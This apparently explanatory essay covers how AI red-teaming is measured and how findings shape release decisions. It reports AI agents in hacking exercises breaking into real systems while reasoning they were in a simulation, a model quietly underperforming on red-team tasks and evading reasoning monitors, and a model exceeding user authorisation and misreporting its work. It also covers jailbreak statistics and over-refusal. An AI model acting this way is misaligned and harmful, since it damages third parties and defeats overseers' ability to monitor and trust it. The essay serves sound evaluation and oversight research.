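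The exercises were part of the cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Many agents already had the hidden text but kept hacking because they had read online that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the extra hacking could not have improved their scores. Training may also have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence it had accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour.

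OpenAI later measured how often a model would attack the infrastructure around an exercise. With ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt, the rate could fall more than 100-fold. The company had also run these tests with its monitors of the models' reasoning turned off. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

This disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three break-ins. In August, the company discovered a fourth in records its first search had missed. All four happened in exercises built by the testing company Irregular. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that it did.

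| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Continued after it was unable to abort the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept reasoning that it was in a simulation |
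| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the company was real |

In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, it concluded instead that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The revised judgement is more convincing because the first relied mainly on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

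Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of behaviour this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within its limits. Anthropic has since added one.

### What changed in test environments

Both companies paused some of their work and added protections. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on a single defence, the configuration of the environment. It now also runs a program that detects attempts to escape, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

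Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- cut the test environment off from the internet by default, and check this before every test;
- have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins;
- make sure that each task has a solution;
- tell the model what it may and may not attack;
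- monitor its reasoning, actions and network traffic while it works.

Anthropic wants testers to state limits as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second may turn out to be false. Britain's AI Security Institute has some evidence that clear limits help. It put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which the internet appeared to be open by mistake. Astra's system card reports that the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

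OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning during any training or testing with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has also separated risky work more strictly from the internet and its other systems.

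These monitors can fail. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, its new blocking program reliably caught the behaviour. But a separate monitor, which reads the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this as true.

Testers also face a conflict between safety and realism. The British institute avoided any danger by having other models imitate the internet, but Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. It might behave differently on a real network. However, giving it access to one could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. In August, the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

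## How to tell whether the testing was any good

When testers find few flaws, the product may be safe or the test may have been weak. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the shop's customer-service assistant has a serious flaw, and the testers then find nothing. If they catch such flaws 90% of the time, the chance that one exists falls to about 9%. If they catch them only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 44%. The manager therefore needs to know how good the testers are at finding flaws, and can't learn that from their list of findings.

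### What an attack success rate measures

The *attack success rate* is the share of adversarial attempts that produce the harmful result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that researchers often count goals instead of attempts. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 harmful goals, and achieves 30 of the goals once each, the success rate is 3% when counted by attempts but 30% when counted by goals.

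A model's failure rate depends on which requests testers choose. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and found that some only asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about politics, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules if a model had granted it. A model that answers such requests looks unsafe even though it did nothing wrong. The rate also depends on how an attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks sent directly through chat, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material it read while working as an agent.

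More attempts also raise the success rate. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, a new attack method scored 89% with 392 attempts at each goal, while an established one scored 31% with one attempt at each. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The team then sent the 160 requests to Llama 2, an old Meta model, 50 times each, without any jailbreak and at a setting that makes answers vary a lot. This scored 83%, compared with 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original study, which used the same model but a different judge. Much of the apparent success of sophisticated attacks may therefore come from repetition.

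The *judge*, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, can change the result even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tried eight attack methods on three small open models and graded the answers with three automated judges (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026). The table shows the success rates of two of the methods.

| Judge | Translating the request into a less common language | Wrapping the request in a fictional story |
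|---|---|---|
| Looks for typical refusal phrases | 96.0% | 66.0% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 62.7% | 0% |
| Language model that checks how specific and convincing the answer is | 2.7% | 37.3% |

The phrase-matching judge counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers to translated requests, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The trained classifier was stricter than the language-model judge about stories but more lenient about translations, so a developer can't err on the side of caution by picking the strictest judge. These small models are poor guides to how often a leading model fails, but a developer testing a leading model also has to choose a judge.

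### Judges' errors and fair comparisons

If a judge's error rates are known, it is easy to calculate how they distort the result. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes:

measured rate = *t* · *a* + *f* · (1 − *a*)

Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures as successes. The measured success rate would be 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. A developer that knows how often the judge recognises successes and wrongly flags failures can calculate the true rate, but it first needs people to grade a sample of the same answers.

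Graders may disagree more than the percentage of answers they agree on suggests. Suppose two graders read the same 1,000 answers and each flags 30 as harmful, but only five of the flagged answers are the same. They agree on 95% of the answers, but two graders who each flagged 30 at random would agree on about 94%. *Cohen's kappa*, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, is only 0.14 here, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Even high agreement doesn't prove that graders are right, because two people without medical training may overlook the same dangerous advice.

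Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if they describe the same thing, with the same kinds of goals, number of attempts and definition of success, and if the tests measure it accurately. Comparing a success rate for one attempt with a rate for 392 attempts is like comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another.

A comparison of two products can be wrong even when the same judge scores both. In an example from the paper, half of all attacks succeed against each product, and the judge correctly scores 80% of the answers from each. The measured success rates can still be 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two products. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing the judge's error rates separately for each product and each attack method.

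### What a clean result shows

If a product fails each test independently with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If the product passes 300 random tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 1%.

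That may be good enough for a function test, but an adversary can keep trying. The *attack budget* is the number of attempts that an adversary is assumed to make. With a budget of *n*, the chance of at least one success is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 tests find nothing | Chance that an adversary succeeds within 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 99% |
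| 0.1% | 74% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 5% |

A product can pass all 300 tests even if an adversary is almost certain to succeed against it. For the adversary's chance of success to be only 5%, the failure rate must be about 0.01%, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, and the rule of three also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the product will face. Adversaries break both assumptions. They choose requests they expect to work, including kinds the testers never tried, and they learn from each refusal. Once one succeeds, thousands of others can copy the attack. A developer can reduce the number of attempts an adversary gets by banning accounts after a few suspicious requests.

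Failures may also be unevenly spread across requests. An average failure rate of 1% could mean that the product fails 1% of the time on every request, or that it always fails on one request in 100 and never on the rest. Someone who picks one request at random and sends it 500 times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in the first case and a 1% chance in the second.

A result can look stronger than it is when the tests depend on one another. OpenAI's agent dots resisted 2,638 email attacks without a failure. If the attacks were independent, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 0.11%. But OpenAI made these attempts in 100 chains, each refining one email, and if each chain counts as a single test, the limit is 3%. In another test, dots received 16,600 malicious emails without a failure, but these also came from only 100 runs, so the limit is between 0.02% and 3%.

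### Forecasting rare failures

A chatbot may receive billions of requests, far more than anyone can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a few hundred requests to try to predict the failures that will appear at that scale. For each request, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it normally refuses. They then take the ten highest probabilities and extend the trend to larger numbers of requests.

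Suppose the worst of 100 requests gets a harmful answer one time in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 gets one time in 1,000. These probabilities are 10^−4 and 10^−3, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The method assumes that it shrinks by a quarter again with every further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The probability would then be 10^−2.25, or about one in 180, for the worst of 10,000 requests, and about one in 50 for the worst of 100,000.

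Jones and colleagues used small sets of requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the risk from larger sets. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts of the risk from the worst request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less work than judging whole answers but is less realistic.

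The method also depends on future requests resembling the test requests and on adversaries not adapting. Developers can use it to predict failures that are likely to appear once millions of people use the product, but a clever attacker may do better than the forecast.

Testers can also find rare failures by sending the same request many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to small open models without using a jailbreak. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once. When it answered each 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

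This result depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of safe requests would seem to have failed by the end. The direction of the finding is convincing, but the true figure could be well below 74%.

To avoid collecting so many answers, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then count each harmful answer as less than one failure. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 answers, they can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from ordinary sampling would have a 5% chance of including any failures.

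Testers need access to the model's internals to do this, which outsiders often lack. An estimate for one request may also be a poor guide to a slightly different one, because Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

### Estimating how many flaws testers missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A developer can do the same with two teams that test a product separately. Suppose team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and six appear on both lists. Team B found six of team A's 20 flaws, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws in the product, its 15 flaws imply a total of 50:

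estimated total = 20 · 15 / 6 = 50

Together the teams found 29 different flaws out of an estimated 50, which leaves about 21 unfound. The estimate is rough, because the total would have been 60 if both teams had found five of the same flaws, and 43 if they had found seven. It also depends on someone's judgment about when two reports describe the same flaw.

The method works only if each team is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the other team has found it. Similar teams tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which makes the estimate too low. If the two teams had shared 12 flaws, the estimate would be 25 in all, with only two unfound. That would be far too low if both teams had worked only in English and the product had dozens of flaws in other languages. Teams with completely different specialities can make the estimate too high, since they may share almost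 no findings even when few flaws remain. A developer that wants a cautious estimate should therefore use teams with different skills, but give them the same parts of the product to test.

*Planted flaws* measure a team's skill more directly. Someone secretly adds ten known weaknesses to the test version, such as a filter that ignores one type of file, and removes them before release. If the testers find eight, they seem to catch about 80% of such flaws. If they also find 20 real flaws, that would suggest the product has about 25 in total. But with only ten planted flaws, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, because the person who invents them will think of familiar weaknesses.

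Planting flaws is especially useful when an AI model does the testing. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that Astra did worse on such work without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A developer that relied on Astra's report alone could conclude that a product was safe when Astra had not tried hard to find its flaws. If Astra also missed flaws that the developer had planted, the developer would know the test was weak.

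A *discovery curve* shows how many new flaws testers find over time. If they find 16 in the first week, eight in the second and four in the third, and the pattern continues, about four more remain. Testers can also check how often their attacks exploit the same flaws. If 10 of their 50 successful attacks each used a flaw that no other attack had used, the chance that the next success will reveal a new flaw is roughly 20%. But a curve can flatten because the testers have run out of ideas, and it may rise again when someone with a different method joins.

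After release, the developer can compare what testers found with what they missed. If testers found 29 flaws before launch and users report 11 more within three months, the testers caught at most 29 out of 40. A product with few users will produce few reports, so the developer has to allow for the number of users when comparing two products. For each missed flaw, it also helps to record whether testers tried the relevant scenario without finding the flaw or never thought to try it.

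Later tests can also produce different results. Astra's system card of 3 September 2026 reported that the model attacked outside targets in 12% of the simulated exercises by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the instructions didn't mention the internet. On 29 September, Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reported a much higher rate from the institute's simulations. The two figures may come from different conditions, so they don't show that Astra's behaviour changed. But someone who had seen only the 12% figure could have been too confident in it.

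### The jailbreak results for GPT-6 Astra

Astra refused 91.5% of the hacking requests in OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's 95% confidence intervals are 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol, so chance in which requests were drawn is very unlikely to explain the gap. The intervals don't account for errors by the judge or a poor choice of requests.

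The choice of requests probably exaggerates the improvement, because attacker programs wrote them to defeat earlier models. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail to refuse 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the 100 requests that the old model failed to refuse, the old model will refuse none of them and the new model will refuse about 90. The new model will seem far safer even though the two are equally robust.

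Even so, some of Astra's improvement is real, because it also did better against the adaptive attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. OpenAI measured those results at different attack budgets, meaning the number of attempts an attacker gets. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of those attempts.

The testing company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from contests held earlier in 2026 to test whether instructions hidden in files or web pages could redirect Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol. The contests ended before OpenAI released either model, so this comparison is probably less biased against Sol.

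A success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts doesn't show what a more patient adversary could do. If every scenario were equally hard, that rate would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and an adversary with 500 attempts would succeed 95% of the time. If instead a few scenarios were easy to break and the rest impossible, the rate would stay at 8.5% however long the adversary kept trying. Gray Swan could find out how the rate changes by allowing more attempts per scenario.

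Good testing also checks whether a model with a high refusal rate is refusing legitimate requests. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, refused 87.5% of the same hacking jailbreaks. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests of every kind, including legitimate ones.

Outside testers provide the most independent evidence. The four firms that attacked Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how many people took part or how many hours they worked. Without those numbers, readers can't tell how long an attacker would need to find one.

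The hours matter because outsiders had broken earlier models quickly. Experts at the British institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Finding it took six hours, and a configuration problem then prevented them from checking OpenAI's fix, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. The security company Penligent reports that the institute also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

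According to GPT-5.6's system card, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of specialised chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. So a large amount of computing doesn't guarantee that testers will find what skilled people can find in an afternoon. The comparable figure for Astra is 200,000 hours, but it covers only part of the work, and OpenAI says its newer attacker programs achieve more with the same computing.

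Given this record, it is encouraging that the four firms found nothing in Astra. It would be more encouraging if the British institute had also tried to jailbreak Astra and failed. The institute tested Astra's own conduct, but OpenAI lists no work by the institute in its account of Astra's jailbreak testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company is working with others in the industry on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which may make it easier to compare companies.

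### Models that recognise tests

More attempts and better judges won't help if a model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), this can make the model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

There is good evidence that models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers tried to predict, from the internal activity of six models, whether a request came from a test. Their predictions scored above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal activity therefore contains information about whether a request is a test, though this may not affect their behavior.

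Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. At one high setting for reasoning effort, 41.1% of Astra's runs included text about being tested, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At the maximum setting, the figure for Astra was 50.6%. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction.

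OpenAI tried to make its tests harder to recognise by having Astra continue 54,218 real coding tasks that employees had given to earlier models. Astra still wrote about being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's actions led to 53% fewer serious warnings than Sol's. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%, so the suspicions Astra wrote down don't explain its better behaviour, though it might have had suspicions it didn't write down.

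Studies disagree about how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, adding thoughts about testing to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. In another, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open models. When researchers altered models' awareness of tests by changing their internal activity, the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

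These differences make it hard to correct a test result by a fixed amount. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The same paper describes a possible remedy, in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users.

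Most of this research concerns a model's own conduct, not its response to malicious users, so its relevance to jailbreak tests is uncertain. Astra's 91.5% is too high if it refuses more readily when a request looks like a test, and too low if it sometimes helps because a test would hurt nobody. The danger to capability tests is clearer, because when OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect this. Kovacs reported that Astra has also held back on red-teaming tasks without being told to, so a low score on a dangerous skill is now weaker evidence that a model lacks the skill.

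### Is red teaming "security theater"?

Feffer and colleagues found in a 2024 study that red-teaming exercises had little in common. They argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk of generative AI comes close to security theater, which makes people feel safer without making them much safer.

They criticized what companies claim for red teaming, but accepted that companies might use it effectively in private. A red team can also be useful without measuring anything. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", because a single reproducible attack is enough to show that a flaw exists. The British institute's work on GPT-5.6 was useful in this way, since OpenAI reproduced the attacks and added countermeasures before launch.

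The institute found new jailbreaks in every round and expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Fixing each reported attack may leave the underlying weakness in place, which is a strong reason not to treat a list of fixes as proof of safety. The testing was still useful, because without it OpenAI would not have known about the problem.

OpenAI's report on Astra answers part of the criticism by including confidence intervals, tests with attackers kept out of training, and an admission that the fixed requests were designed to beat older models. It omits how many hours the four firms spent attacking Astra and the error rates of the judges in its jailbreak tests. OpenAI could also have asked the firms to attack GPT-5.6 Sol for the same number of hours, without telling them which model was which. If they had broken Sol but not Astra, their failure to break Astra would be much better evidence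 that it is harder to misuse.

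## How findings affect the release decision

Testing can show a developer what is wrong with a product, but someone still has to decide whether to release it. That person needs to know how serious each finding is, whether the fix worked and how much risk is left.

### From a finding to a decision

In the invented example, the shop's customer-service assistant paid a $60 refund without looking up an order in 7 of 20 runs. The tester gives this finding a *severity rating* based on how much harm one success does, how much skill it takes and how often someone could repeat it. The rating is high because the misuse is easy to repeat, although each loss is only $60. The shop should decide before testing starts what each rating leads to, for example that it won't launch while a high-severity finding is open. Otherwise a manager with a launch date to meet has a reason to argue for a lower rating.

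The product team then fixes the flaw. It could use the system prompt to tell the assistant to check every order, but a fraudster might persuade the assistant to skip the check. A rule in the payment software that blocks any refund without a matching order would be safer, because it works whatever the assistant does.

In the retest, all 20 attempts fail. If the old success rate of 35% still applied, that would happen only about once in 5,500 retests, so the fix has clearly helped. But 20 failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 14%. The testers therefore make 300 more attempts, varying the wording, goods and amounts. If these all fail too, fraudsters who send similar requests will probably succeed less than 1% of the time.

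The shop can now estimate the *residual risk*, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place:

residual risk = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If fraudsters made 5,000 attempts a month, the unfixed assistant would cost the shop about $105,000 a month. At a 1% success rate, the monthly loss would be $3,000. Blocking accounts after a few false claims might cut the attempts to 1,000 and the loss to $600. But these estimates don't include attacks unlike the ones the testers tried, and fraudsters will look for those too.

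The shop can reasonably accept a loss of $3,000 because the money is its own, but a social network that decides how many fake nudes are tolerable is accepting a risk on behalf of people who had no say in the decision.

The shop records who made the decision, which version it covers, what evidence they had and what would make them reconsider, such as more than $5,000 in false refunds in a month. Without that last entry, managers may get used to a loss they would not have approved in advance.

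OpenAI has a similar process for its models' most dangerous capabilities. Staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. At the next level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. The framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", and one might not help much, because nobody can count attempts to start a pandemic the way a shop counts false refunds.

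### The choices

| Choice | Evidence it calls for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The final version passed its retests and no severe finding is open | The shop's assistant after the refund fix |
| Release with limits | The limit stops the dangerous use, even when testers try to get round it | An image editor that can't publish its pictures |
| Restrict to vetted users | These users need the dangerous function, and the checks on them work | Advanced security work with GPT-6 Astra |
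| Delay | More time would answer a particular question or allow a particular fix | OpenAI's open-weight model in July 2025 |
| Cancel or withdraw | No available fix or limit reduces the risk enough | GPT-6.1 Astra before launch, the flattering GPT-4o update after it |

A developer needs more evidence before a release that it can't undo, such as publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can keep a copy and run it without the developer's filters or account checks. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that OpenAI postponed its open-weight model for the second time that summer to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas.

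### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on test results from the previous few days and experts' assessments. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

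OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, and expanded the tests of its safeguards. It also told the Trump administration it planned to delay the release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had done so voluntarily (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

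The two-week training pause that summer had a different cause, the July break-in at Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many Astra jobs were still on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. Its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

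These measures were expensive, and OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, had not announced similar ones. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's own experts had watched Astra break into a well-protected browser and operating system. Tests by an outside company, Irregular, had more mixed results. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for the lower rating, which would have required fewer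 safeguards. Its choice of the higher rating is some evidence that it applied the framework in good faith.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Staff had set out the case in an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. The public can read only a summary, because the full report contains information that could help attackers.

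OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. Organisations in its Daybreak programme, which vets people who do defensive security work, received it first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get it within days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the phased rollout with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, another model with strong hacking skills.

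### The risks OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to. Reading a model's written reasoning is an important part of OpenAI's monitoring, so this safeguard was weaker for Astra, even though Astra was the more dangerous model.

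OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because the model seemed better behaved. In simulations based on the exercises that led to the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But Astra often recognises tests, so its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence than it seems. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* also criticises OpenAI more generally for drawing broad conclusions about alignment from counts of warnings in everyday tasks.

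Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caveat to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. The caveat is correct but would have been more useful on release day. The card's change log at least lets readers see what OpenAI added and when, as any good record of a release decision should.

### Restricting the strongest functions

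At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use it, because an attacker who stole a trusted account would also get the stronger functions.

A hypothetical example shows why restricting access can help. Suppose ten million accounts use Astra, one in 1,000 belongs to a criminal, and each criminal asks once for a working proof that a software flaw is exploitable. In OpenAI's tests, the completion rate was 92% with Daybreak Blue and 2.4% with ordinary safeguards. At those rates, the criminals would get about 9,200 proofs if everyone had Daybreak Blue. If only 5,000 vetted accounts had it, and criminals were as common among them as among all accounts, the criminals would get about 245 proofs, about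 240 of them through ordinary accounts.

This calculation overstates how well the ordinary safeguards work, because criminals can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2.4% chance of producing a proof, a criminal who tried 100 times would have a 91% chance of getting at least one. OpenAI therefore also watches for patterns across an account's requests. It can add monitoring, make the model refuse more requests, remove access to some functions or ban the account.

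Restrictions also hinder honest users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged they would block some legitimate attempts to find and fix weaknesses. Its safeguards might also interrupt work unrelated to security, particularly long tasks. In OpenAI's test of authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, Astra completed 7.4% of the tasks under ordinary safeguards and 76.9% in Daybreak Blue. A security team could find even the higher rate frustrating.

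### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CNN that the new version was less "lazy" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on two other points (Egypt Independent, *‘Didn’t quite meet the bar’*, 2026). It didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised, and it didn't report accurately enough on its work. Ray adds that OpenAI saw what it considered high levels of deception (*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Stanciuc also lists honesty among the tests the model failed (*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026).

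Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle is annoying, but one that never gives up may try to get around a restriction its user set on purpose.

Outside experts mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt a rollout but objected to leaving such decisions to the company. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" and asked for independent oversight of how companies make these decisions. He also warned that training a model to pass the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable rules and thought talk of slowing down was beside the point.

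Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate over the release decision strange, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. A carmaker's customers can find out how often the brakes fail, but Baronchelli noted that the information OpenAI had released didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

### Can tests stop a launch?

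OpenAI's 2026 cancellation shows that findings can affect the release decision. The company had a finished or nearly finished model, a planned launch and competitors, and it still cancelled. In April 2025, by contrast, it launched a GPT-4o update that flattered users, although some expert testers had felt that something was off. It probably helped that the testers in 2026 had results as well as a feeling.

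But OpenAI had unusually good reasons to cancel. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so customers lost only an improvement. The flaws would also have hurt paying customers directly, because the agent exceeded its instructions and then misreported what it had done. And the decision came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, when another incident would have been especially embarrassing. It would be much harder for the company to cancel a model that served its customers perfectly but also made it easier to defraud strangers.

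The August delay is better evidence about misuse, since malicious hackers were one of the two dangers that OpenAI cited. The findings changed when and how OpenAI released the model, but didn't stop the release. That isn't necessarily a failure, because safeguards are meant to make a release safe enough. But OpenAI set the standard, judged whether it had met it, and stood to profit from deciding that it had.

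The public also doesn't know how many serious findings companies have overruled. A manager's decision to launch despite a worrying report may never become public, whereas a cancelled launch is reported in the news. To work out how often tests change decisions, outsiders would need a list of all serious findings and what the company did about each one.

### Release conditions at three companies

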